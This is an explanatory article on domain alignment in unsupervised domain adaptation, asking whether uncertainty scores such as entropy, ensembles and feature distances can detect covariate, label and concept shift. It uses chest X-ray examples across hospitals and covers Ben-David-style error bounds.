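# Does model uncertainty flag shifted inputs after domain alignment?

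## What are domain alignment and predictive uncertainty?

Domain adaptation is the area of machine learning concerned with models trained in one setting and used in another. The source domain supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain is where the model will be used. Domain alignment is a popular form of adaptation that trains the model so that its internal features, the numbers it computes from each input, have nearly the same distribution in both domains. Predictive uncertainty is a score attached to each prediction, meant to be higher when the model is less sure. People who use an aligned model in a new setting want this score to identify the inputs the model handles badly, but it may not, because most uncertainty scores depend on the features that alignment has changed.

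Engineers might want to train a classifier on chest X-rays from hospital A, which radiologists have labelled "healthy" or "pneumonia", and use it at hospital B. Hospital B has plenty of unlabelled X-rays, but labelling them would take scarce medical expertise, and its scanners, exposure settings and patients differ from A's. *A Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Framework for Medical Image Classification Using RKHS-MMD* (2026) covers almost exactly this case, with two chest X-ray collections from different medical centres. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) tested ten adaptation algorithms on eleven transfers between brain scan cohorts, chest X-ray collections and two kinds of retinal image.

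### The adaptation setting

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives the usual formal statement of the problem. The engineers have n pairs (x, y) from A, where x is a scan and y is its label, and m unlabeled scans from B. They want a classifier with low target risk, which here means a low error rate on B's scans. This is called *unsupervised* domain adaptation because B's scans are unlabeled, though A's are labeled.

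The classifier has two parts. An encoder g turns a scan x into a list of features z = g(x), and a predictor h turns z into a probability for each class. The training objective adds two quantities:

loss = (classification loss on A's labelled scans) + λ × (distance between the distributions of g(x) at A and at B)

The engineers choose the weight λ; Xiong and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. At each training step, the encoder processes a batch of scans from A and a batch from B. The classification loss uses only the batch from A, while the distance uses both. The training algorithm then adjusts g and h to lower the sum.

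Training needs both terms. Sun and Saenko (2016) point out in *Deep CORAL* that an encoder could bring the distance to zero by mapping every scan to a single point, which would leave the predictor unable to tell scans apart. The classification loss prevents this. They also tested training without the distance term, moving from shop photographs of office objects to webcam pictures, and the two sets of features ended up at least 100 times further apart than with it.

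The objective uses no labels from B, and the engineers also lack them when choosing among finished models. Xiong and colleagues trained more than 80,000 models and found that a good one usually existed for each transfer, but rules that select a model without target labels did not reliably find it. Even the rule that turned out to work best for each transfer selected models whose balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) was, on average, 6.4 percentage points below that of the best model available. The objective also has no term for uncertainty, so whatever alignment does to an uncertainty score is a side effect.

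### Three ways to reduce the distance

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares the two groups of features through a kernel, a function k(u, v) that is large when two feature vectors lie close together and small when they lie far apart. Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, built it into a deep network. Its square is

MMD² = mean of k(a, a′) + mean of k(b, b′) − 2 × mean of k(a, b)

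where a and a′ are the features of two random scans from A, and b and b′ those of two random scans from B. The quantity is large when scans resemble others from their own hospital more than they resemble scans from the other one. Suppose there is a single feature, equal to 0 for every scan at A and 1 for every scan at B, and the kernel is exp(−(u − v)²/2). Similarity within each hospital is 1, similarity across hospitals is about 0.61, and MMD² is about 1 + 1 − 1.21 = 0.79. If B's feature moved to 0 as well, MMD² would fall to 0.

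*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) equivalently defines MMD as the largest difference between the two groups in the average value of any function from a family fixed by the kernel. For a large class of kernels, called characteristic, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This guarantee applies to whole distributions, but training uses batches of a few dozen scans, where a poorly chosen kernel can miss a real difference. Long and colleagues therefore combined several kernels. They also applied the penalty to several of the network's last layers at once, because they reasoned that later layers are the most specific to the source data.

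The method is still used with much larger models. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports a study that fine-tuned a pathology model while reducing a local form of MMD across hospitals. This raised performance from 81.61% to 83.79% at hospitals that were not in the training data.

**Correlation alignment (CORAL)** compares only the covariance matrices of the features at the two hospitals, which record how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. Sun and Saenko's loss is the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two matrices, divided by 4d², where d is the number of features. It takes little compute and is simple to optimise, but a loss of zero means only that the covariances agree. Adding 5 to every feature at B would leave the loss unchanged, because covariance doesn't depend on the average. A feature could also take only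 the values −1 and +1 at A, equally often, and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 at B without increasing the loss, because its variance is 1 at both. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) notes that the method captures only second-order statistics and may not preserve higher-order structure.

**A domain discriminator** replaces the fixed formula with a second classifier. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes a domain-adversarial network, in which the discriminator receives the features z and predicts whether the scan came from A or B. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to lower its error, and the encoder's weights to raise that error while keeping the diagnosis right on A's scans. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and discriminator implements this in ordinary training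 software. It passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the training signal on its way back. After training, the engineers can discard the discriminator and keep g and h.

A discriminator can also measure how far apart two sets of features are. Ganin and colleagues train a new classifier on part of the features, measure its error rate ε on the rest, and compute 2(1 − 2ε). The result is 2 if the classifier separates the hospitals perfectly and 0 if it does no better than guessing. A result near 0 means this classifier could not distinguish A from B, but a stronger one might. With any of the three methods, "aligned" means close by the chosen measure. Whether closeness also brings a low error rate at B is a separate question, with its own theory and counterexamples.

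### Scores of uncertainty

A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities p₁, …, p_K that add up to 1. The simplest uncertainty scores use those probabilities directly. Others need several predictions for the same scan, a different output layer, or the features.

| Score | How to compute it | Networks to train | Passes per scan |
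|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the top probability | 1 − max p_c | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy | −Σ p_c log p_c | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Switch off a random share of the network's units on each pass; measure the spread of the S predictions | 1 | S |
| Ensemble disagreement | Train M networks from different random starts; measure the spread of their predictions | M | M |
| Predicted variance (regression) | Output a mean μ and a variance σ²; use σ² | 1 | 1 |
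| Evidential output | Output an amount of evidence e_c ≥ 0 for each class; use K / Σ(e_c + 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Distance to training features | Distance from z to the nearest class average in the training features | 1 | 1 |

With only two classes, the top probability and the entropy rank scans identically. They can part ways with three or more.

Predicted variance applies when the output is a quantity, not a class. The network's loss penalizes errors that are large relative to the variance it predicted, and also penalizes predicting a large variance everywhere. *Neural network prediction of strong lensing systems with domain adaptation* (Agarwal, Ćiprijanović and Nord, 2024) combined predicted variance with alignment in a network that estimates the size of a gravitational lens from an image. A gravitational lens is a galaxy that bends the light of another behind it. The source domain was nearly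 noiseless simulated images with known answers, and the target domain was images with realistic noise. The loss was the variance-based prediction loss on the source plus 1.4 times the MMD between the source and target features.

Some uncertainty scores are better than others. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, treats ensembles of independently trained networks as the baseline that other methods should outperform. Ensembles commonly have five members, and adding more helps little. Correcting each member's confidence separately removes part of the ensemble's advantage. Monte Carlo dropout takes far less computation to train but tends to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, because all its variants stay close to one solution.

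*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) cites a proof that evidential networks with different estimates of ignorance can reach the same training loss, so a low loss does not show that a network's estimate is right.

Measuring how far an input's features are from the training features can detect unfamiliar inputs as well as an ensemble does, in a single pass through the network. However, Gillis and Trappenberg warn that these distances are sensitive to how the network was built and trained. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) favours the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features vary little.

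### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a faint shadow on an X-ray may be compatible with both labels, however many scans the model has trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant data. If A's collection contains no children, the model has little basis for classifying a child's X-ray, and training on labelled scans of children would reduce this uncertainty.

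Ensembles give a standard way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the averaged prediction measures total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the members' predictions measures the aleatoric part. The difference, called the mutual information, measures how much the members disagree and serves as the epistemic part.

An ensemble of two networks might give the faint shadow a pneumonia probability of 0.5 from both networks, and the child's scan a probability of 1 from one network and 0 from the other. The averaged prediction is 0.5 for both scans, so total entropy is 0.69 for both (using natural logarithms). For the faint shadow, each network's own entropy is also 0.69, which leaves an epistemic part of 0, while for the child's scan each network's own entropy is 0, so the epistemic part is 0.69. Total entropy alone cannot distinguish the two scans, and a hospital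 that used it to find unfamiliar patients would also flag many ordinary but ambiguous X-rays.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the arithmetic makes it look. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as aleatoric under one model and epistemic under another. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the related point that measuring something else about each case can reduce supposedly irreducible noise. For example, a second X-ray from the side might show what the faint shadow is.

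Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, considers a case much like the child's scan, in which only two models remain possible, and they are fully confident and contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still possible. Other researchers define it by how well the training data support the prediction. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty altogether, because it finds that view contradictory. For the hospitals, it is probably enough to call uncertainty epistemic to the extent that more labelled scans of the right kind would remove it.

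### Calibration and ranking

An uncertainty score can be good because its values are accurate probabilities or because it ranks cases in the right order.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it this way: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

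ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a radiologist at B checks 20 of the model's predictions. Twelve have confidence 0.9, and 9 of those are right, so the accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. The other eight have confidence 0.6, and 4 are right, so the accuracy is 0.5 and the gap is 0.1. The ECE is (12/20) × 0.15 + (8/20) × 0.1 = 0.13. The model is overconfident in both bins here, but the ECE would be the same if it were underconfident by the same amounts. The ECE also depends on the number of bins.

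A model's calibration depends on the population it is applied to. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by a single number before the softmax, corrects most overconfidence, but choosing that number requires labelled examples from that population. Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, identify the lack of target labels as a main obstacle to using such methods after adaptation. The engineers can calibrate their model on A's scans, but this doesn't guarantee that it will be calibrated on B's.

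The standard measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where "positive" means whatever the score is meant to detect. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A score can pass one test and fail the other. If the model were right on 65% of scans and gave every scan a confidence of 0.65, its ECE would be 0, but its AUROC for finding errors would be 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) reported the opposite case in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. When they gave a classifier of handwritten digits images of pure noise, its top probability averaged 91%, which is far too high for images that contain no digit. The top probability was usually even higher for real digits, so it still separated noise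 from digits with an AUROC of 0.90.

A hospital has to pick a threshold for the score. The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate is the share of negatives flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of positives. For example, if 20 of 1,000 scans show a disease absent from the model's training data, and these count as the positives, a false-positive rate of 20% means that the hospital catches 19 of the 20 and also sends 196 ordinary scans for review. Papers differ on which group counts as positive. Swapping the groups and reversing the score can change this rate, although it doesn't change the AUROC.

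### What a flag could mean

When a scan is flagged for high uncertainty, the flag could be taken to mean at least three things: that the scan comes from the target domain, that it belongs to no class the model knows, or that the prediction is likely to be wrong. Some of these can be true of a scan when others are not.

| Scan and prediction | From the target? | No known class? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
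| Clear pneumonia at B, classified "pneumonia" | Yes | No | No |
| Faint pneumonia at A, classified "healthy" | No | No | Yes |
| Tuberculosis at A, classified "pneumonia" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pneumonia on B's darker images, classified "healthy" | Yes | No | Yes |

A perfect detector of the target domain would flag every scan at B, including those the model reads correctly, so it would not help decide which scans a radiologist should recheck. A perfect detector of unknown classes would miss both pneumonia cases that the model classified as healthy. The common term "out-of-distribution input", meaning an input from outside the training distribution, is ambiguous here because it can refer to a scan from B, a scan from a third hospital or a disease missing from the training labels.

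Hendrycks and Gimpel's early experiments show how much one score's performance can vary across these tasks. They trained a model to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text and used its top probability as the score. The score detected the model's errors on that newspaper with an AUROC of 0.96. Its AUROC was 0.80 for distinguishing newspaper text from tweets, but only 0.61 for distinguishing it from weblogs, which are closer to newspaper style. In a separate test on newsgroup messages, the AUROC was 0.89 for detecting errors and 0.75 for detecting messages on subjects left out of training. None of these models had undergone domain alignment.

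The three meanings also require different evidence. The engineers can already test for target detection because they know which hospital each scan came from. They need diagnoses from B to learn whether the score finds unknown diseases or wrong predictions there.

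## Which kinds of shift can an uncertainty score see?

An uncertainty score at hospital B depends only on the scan, because nobody has labelled B's scans. It can therefore warn of a shift when the scans differ between the two hospitals, but not when the same scans go with different diagnoses.

### Five ways for two hospitals to differ

The data at each hospital follow a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting scan x together with label y. It factors in two ways:

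p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The first version samples a scan and then a diagnosis for it, while the second samples a diagnosis and then a scan of someone who has it. Each standard kind of shift changes one of these factors.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs, p(x) | Label given input | More elderly patients, but a given scan means the same |
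| Label shift | Class frequencies, p(y) | Inputs within each class | More pneumonia, which looks the same as at A |
| Concept shift | Label given input | Possibly p(x) | Radiologists call a faint shadow "pneumonia" that A's would call "healthy" |
| Conditional shift | Inputs within each class | Class frequencies, p(y) | A scanner that makes every image darker |
| New class | The set of possible labels | Possibly everything else | Tuberculosis, which A's labels do not include |

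Conditional shift and new classes don't fit well into the familiar categories of covariate, label and concept shift. A change in p(x|y) usually alters both p(x) and p(y|x), so conditional shift looks like covariate and concept shift at once. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, describes how to produce shifts by reweighting the rows of one dataset. If the weights depend only on the features, p(y|x) stays the same and the result is covariate shift. If the weights change the mix of features within each class but leave the class proportions alone, the result is conditional shift. A new class could count as an extreme label shift in which the class's frequency rises from zero, but label shift holds p(x|y) fixed, and A has no p(x|y) for that class.

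The definition of covariate shift also does not cover inputs that occur in only one domain. If B treats children and A never did, A's data do not determine p(y|x) for a child's scan, so there is no fact about whether it "stayed the same". Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measures of concept shift can take arbitrary values when such inputs exist. Their alternative measure pairs source inputs with nearby target inputs and compares the labels within each pair.

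### Which shifts to expect

It matters whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs. If a radiologist wrote each label after looking at the scan, the scan caused the label. In that case, p(y|x) should stay the same when the patients or scanners change, provided the radiologists at both hospitals follow the same rules. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) treats labelling from medical images this way, and lists different scanner makes and imaging protocols as common causes of covariate shift.

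If the label comes from a laboratory test for infection, it records the disease that caused the shadow on the scan. When an outbreak brings in more cases, p(x|y) then stays stable, and label shift is the natural description. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, use disease causing symptoms as their example of this "anti-causal" structure. They warn that a method designed for one causal structure can discard useful information under another. The same X-rays could have either structure, depending on where their labels came from.

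Concept shift is most plausible when the input omits something that affects the label. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that this is common in tables, which often lack relevant variables, and that shifts in p(x) are more typical of images, because people label different images consistently.

Real shifts often combine covariate shift and concept shift. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) notes that the two almost always occur together in images, since noise changes an image and also makes its class more ambiguous. A change in record-keeping can also cause both. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) considers patients whose health and outcomes stay the same while clinicians change what they record and when. Because the model works from the records,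 both its inputs and their relation to the outcome shift. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), a hypothetical sepsis model fails at a new site where staff measure vital signs differently. Reweighting the training data, a standard correction for covariate shift, barely helps because the link between the measurements and sepsis has also changed.

### Covariate shift and distance from the data

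An uncertainty score based on output probabilities rises under covariate shift only if the shift moves inputs towards regions where the model is uncertain. For example, a model with one feature x might give pneumonia the probability sigmoid(2x), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This model is most uncertain at x = 0, the boundary between its two classes. Suppose all of A's scans lie between −2 and 2.

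| Position of the scan | Confidence |
|---|---|
| x = 0.1, near the boundary | 0.55 |
| x = 1, typical of A | 0.88 |
| x = 2, the edge of A's data | 0.98 |
| x = 5, far outside A's data | 0.99995 |

If B's scans cluster near 0, the score flags many of them. But if they cluster near 5, where the model has no training data, they get lower uncertainty scores than any scan at A. The engineers might still notice that the scores at B are oddly low, but only if they compare the whole distribution of scores rather than only watching for high ones.

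Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a large family of neural networks whose units output max(0, t), become almost fully confident when almost any input is scaled up far enough. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and applies a single linear formula, plus a constant, within each. As almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the raw output for each class changes at a constant rate, so one class's lead over the others grows without limit and its softmax confidence tends to 1. The proof requires that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in a region. Identical coefficients would be very unusual in a normally trained network.

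Temperature scaling does not help, because the gap still grows without limit after division by a constant. Neither does refusing to answer below some confidence level, since these inputs pass any such test. Some classifiers avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular training points, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU network, and this class's probability dominates those of the original classes far from the training data.

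Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded and an X-ray can't be scaled up forever. The hospitals can't use the theorem to estimate how often a strange scan will get high confidence, but it does rule out treating high confidence as evidence that a scan is familiar. A score based on distance to the training features would rise at x = 5 if the features preserve the difference between that input and the training data, but alignment may remove that difference.

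Covariate shift can also increase errors without changing the scores. Suppose A treats only adults, so the model has learned nothing about age, and half of B's patients are children, in whom a certain shadow is less often pneumonia. If the model computes the same features for that shadow in a child as in an adult, it will give both the same score but be wrong more often about the children.

### Label shift and the mix of scores

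With label shift, every kind of scan at B also exists at A, but the proportions differ. Suppose healthy scans have an average entropy of 0.1 and pneumonia scans 0.6. If pneumonia makes up 10% of cases at A, the average entropy there is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15. If it makes up 50% at B, the average there is 0.35. The average more than doubles even though B has no new kinds of scan, and it would fall if pneumonia were rarer at B than at A.

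The change in the average does not put the flags on the right scans. Label shift changes p(y|x) as well, because a disease that is more common overall is also more likely behind any given ambiguous shadow. Going from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds of pneumonia by nine for every scan. If the model is well calibrated at A, then:

- a scan with a pneumonia probability of 0.5 at A should have 0.9 at B, so the model is too unsure about it;
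- a scan with a probability of 0.1 at A should have 0.5 at B, so the model calls it healthy with 90% confidence and is wrong half the time.

The second kind of scan is the dangerous one, and a confidence threshold set at A would let it through.

If the engineers knew that only the class frequencies had changed, they could infer from the average of 0.35 that half of B's patients have pneumonia. But a blurrier scanner could also raise the average to 0.35, and that would need a different remedy. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that corrections for a change in image acquisition fail when the real change is in prevalence. It presents a method for distinguishing prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two, and reports that the method works on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images.

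A change in class frequencies may also have little effect on accuracy. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) separately varied the proportions of three classes and the amount of noise in the inputs, and measured accuracy on an unchanged test set. The changes in proportions lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average, and the noise lowered it by about 20 points. But the changes in proportions were moderate, and accuracy could fall further for a disease that is rare at one hospital and common at another.

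### Concept shift with the same inputs

No score of this kind can detect pure concept shift. A score is a function u(x) of the scan, so its distribution at B depends only on u and the distribution of scans at B. Under pure concept shift, p(x) is the same at both hospitals, so the scores have the same distribution too. This is true whether the score uses entropy, an ensemble or a distance. Training on B's unlabelled scans, as alignment does, doesn't help, because those scans contain no information about the change.

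Suppose half the scans at each hospital have a mark. At A, 90% of patients with the mark and 10% of those without it have pneumonia. At B, these percentages are reversed. A model that relies on the mark is 90% accurate at A and 10% accurate at B, but the unlabelled scans have the same distribution at both hospitals, and so do the scores. This is also a conditional shift, since half the patients have pneumonia at both hospitals and only the appearance of the two classes differs. A change in p(x|y) affects the distribution of scores only to the extent that it doesn't cancel out across the classes.

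Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, tried a milder version on Covertype, a dataset of forest types, by swapping two easily confused classes in a region holding 22% of the data. Measures that used only the inputs showed exactly zero change. A measure that also used the labels from both versions detected the swap at nine standard deviations.

An uncertainty score may flag some inputs from a new class and miss others. Tuberculosis that looks a little like both "healthy" and "pneumonia" may get a high uncertainty score, but tuberculosis that looks just like pneumonia will get a confident wrong answer.

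### Alarms on real shifts

An alarm based on uncertainty catches many harmful shifts but also goes off for harmless ones. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues tested this in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) on 14 shifts with prior-fitted networks, pretrained models that take a labelled table as input and classify new rows without further training. None of the models had undergone domain alignment. They ran the alarms on batches of 128 unlabelled cases, with thresholds set to give 5% false alarms when nothing had shifted. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points.

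The top probability flagged at least 96% of batches for six of the seven harmful shifts, and 74% for the seventh, which involved heart disease data. Entropy did about equally well. However, the top probability also wrongly flagged between 22% and 100% of batches on the seven harmless shifts. It flagged every batch from Adult, a census dataset where the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

False alarms occur because a monitor that watches the inputs or features responds to movement anywhere, but when p(y|x) stays the same, a shift changes accuracy only by moving cases into or out of the region where the model is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues built a monitor that retrains part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the new batch while staying correct on labelled source cases. It raised no alarms on Adult, but it gave false alarms on almost every batch of two other harmless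 shifts. They conclude that no monitor of this type can raise alarms for all harmful shifts and only those, and they say theirs is not meant to detect pure label shift or concept shift.

### How much of a performance drop comes from each part?

Once a hospital has some labels from the target, it can ask how much of the lost accuracy came from a change in p(x), which a score has some chance of detecting, and how much from p(y|x). Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method for this. The difficulty is that p(y|x) at A and B is comparable only for inputs that occur at both. They therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both places. If R_A(x) and R_B(x) are the model's error rates on input x at each hospital, then:

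error at B − error at A
= [average of R_A over S − average of R_A over A's inputs]
\+ [average of R_B − R_A over S]
\+ [average of R_B over B's inputs − average of R_B over S]

The first and last terms count as shift in p(x), and the middle term as shift in p(y|x).

Suppose that A's patients are 60% middle-aged and 40% elderly, and B's are 40% elderly and 60% children. At A the model errs on 5% of middle-aged and 10% of elderly patients, and at B on 20% of elderly patients and 30% of children. Its overall error is 7% at A and 26% at B. Only elderly patients occur at both, so they make up S. The three terms are 10 − 7 = 3, 20 − 10 = 10 and 26 − 20 = 6 points. The first and third terms attribute 9 points of the 19-point increase to p(x), and the second attributes 10 to p(y|x). This split is partly a convention. If B's radiologists also label children by unusual rules, the effect counts under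 p(x), because A has no children to compare them with. An average can also hide a group on which the model does much worse, and *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to search for such groups.

Cai and colleagues showed that the split can help identify a remedy. They trained a model to predict employment from census data in West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed a substantial part of the drop to p(y|x), and adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under. The method correctly attributed the drop in accuracy to p(x), and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

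Oda instead measures the two parts with two classifiers that guess which hospital a case came from. One uses only the scan, and the other uses the scan and the diagnosis. The concept part is how much adding the diagnosis lowers the loss. If the scans have the same distribution at both hospitals and each scan has one definite diagnosis, dividing this amount by ln 2 gives the share of scans on which the hospitals disagree. But if the scanners leave marks that identify the hospital perfectly, the first classifier is always right, and adding the diagnosis can't lower the loss. The concept part is then zero however much the hospitals disagree, so Oda advises treating such a result as inconclusive. This could easily happen with hospitals whose scanners are visibly different.

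In tabular data, most large drops seem to come from p(y|x). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied Cai and colleagues' method to 169 pairs of source and target, mostly US states, where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of the pairs, p(y|x) accounted for more than half of the drop (the paper's introduction gives 80%). Their selected cases show how much the share varies:

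| Prediction task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from p(y given x) |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi data, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
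| Income, mostly young to mostly older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% |

The later version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, also found that algorithms designed to be robust to shift did no better than ordinary ones.

These figures probably overstate the problem for X-rays. Liu and colleagues expect strong shifts in p(y|x) to be less common in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label. Cai and colleagues ran one test on images, using satellite photographs of land use. For an ordinarily trained network, most of the drop came from a shift in the distribution of its features, which fits this expectation, but for an aligned network most of it came from a shift in the relation of labels to features.

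There is also some evidence that the visible part of a shift helps predict the invisible part. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) studied how well effects measured at some sites carry over to others. Covariate shift did not explain all the differences between sites, but the remaining shift in the conditional distribution was often smaller than the covariate shift, and the size of the covariate shift helped predict its size. If the same pattern held across hospitals, a small change in the scans would be mildly reassuring that the relation between scans and diagnoses had not changed much either. The engineers would still need some labels from B to check whether the pattern holds.

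## Why can shift remain after features have been aligned?

Alignment gives the features the same distribution at both hospitals, but a given feature value can still correspond to different diagnoses at A and B. The training objective can't correct this, because it uses no diagnoses from B. An aligned model can therefore classify A's scans accurately, produce features that no discriminator can trace to a hospital, and still be wrong about many of B's scans.

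### The Ben-David bound

The usual justification for alignment is a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. For every classifier in a chosen family,

error at B ≤ error at A + divergence + best joint error

The divergence compares the hospitals without using labels. Two classifiers in the family may disagree on a different share of A's scans than of B's, and the divergence is the largest difference between these shares across all pairs. The best joint error is the lowest sum of the errors at A and B that a single classifier in the family can achieve.

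*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) outlines a short proof. Let h be the trained model and h* the classifier with the best joint error.

1. Whenever h is wrong at B, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So h's error at B is at most h*'s error at B plus their rate of disagreement there.
2. Their rate of disagreement at B is at most their rate at A plus the divergence.
3. Whenever h and h* disagree at A, at least one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement at A is at most the sum of their errors there.

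Putting the steps together gives the bound, because h*'s errors at the two hospitals add up to the best joint error.

Suppose the model errs on 4% of A's scans, the divergence is 0.5 and the best joint error is 3%. The upper bound on the error at B is then 57%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. If alignment cut the divergence to 0.02 and changed nothing else, the bound would fall to 9%.

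But alignment can also raise the best joint error. Once training has fixed the encoder, only classifiers that use its features remain. Restricting the choice to this smaller family can't increase the largest disagreement gap, but it can't lower the best joint error either. Johansson and colleagues conclude that minimising the usual training objective doesn't necessarily minimise the bound. In *Robust Domain Adaptation*, Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020) add that the gain from alignment has to exceed the rise in joint error, which nobody can guarantee in practice. Measuring the best joint error would require diagnoses from B.

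### Perfect alignment with reversed labels

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number and perfect alignment raises the lowest achievable joint error from 0 to 1.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Uniform on (−1, 0) | Uniform on (1, 2) |
| Label is 1 when | x > −1/2 | x < 3/2 |
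| Encoder | z = x + 1 | z = x − 1 |
| Features | Uniform on (0, 1) | Uniform on (0, 1) |
| In terms of z, label is 1 when | z > 1/2 | z < 1/2 |

Before encoding, a classifier that outputs 1 when x lies between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 otherwise, is correct in both domains. The encoder adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs, so the features have identical distributions and every measure of distance between them is zero. However, it also maps inputs with opposite labels to the same feature value. For example, the source input −0.25 has label 1 and the target input 1.75 has label 0, but both become 0.75, so any classifier that uses the features gets one of them wrong. This happens at every feature value z, so the source and target errors always add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target input.

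An encoder that used z = 2 − x for target inputs would have avoided the problem. The target features would still be uniform on (0, 1), but label 1 would go with z > 1/2 in both domains. Both encoders reach zero distance and allow zero source error, so the training objective does not favor either one.

The example is artificial and doesn't show how often real networks end up with reversed labels, but it does show that aligned features can go with different labels in the two domains. Zhao and colleagues proved another upper bound, whose last term is the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules. That term is zero under covariate shift, but the covariate shift has to hold for the features and not only for the inputs. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes an ideal case in which the features have the same distribution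 in both domains and each feature value goes with the same labels, so every predictor has the same error in both. Alignment works only towards matching the feature distributions.

### What the encoder discards

The relation of label to input can be the same at both hospitals for scans and yet differ for features. Johansson and colleagues show this with a formula for what a feature value means at B:

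p_B(y|z) = Σ p(y|x) p_B(x) / Σ p_B(x)

Both sums run over all scans x that the encoder maps to z, and they become integrals for continuous inputs. The formula for A replaces p_B(x) with p_A(x). At each hospital, the meaning of a feature value is therefore an average over the scans that share it, weighted by how common each scan is there. If the encoder gives the same features to scans that mean different things, the averages at A and B can differ. Only an invertible encoder, which gives every scan different features, rules this out for every pair of hospitals.

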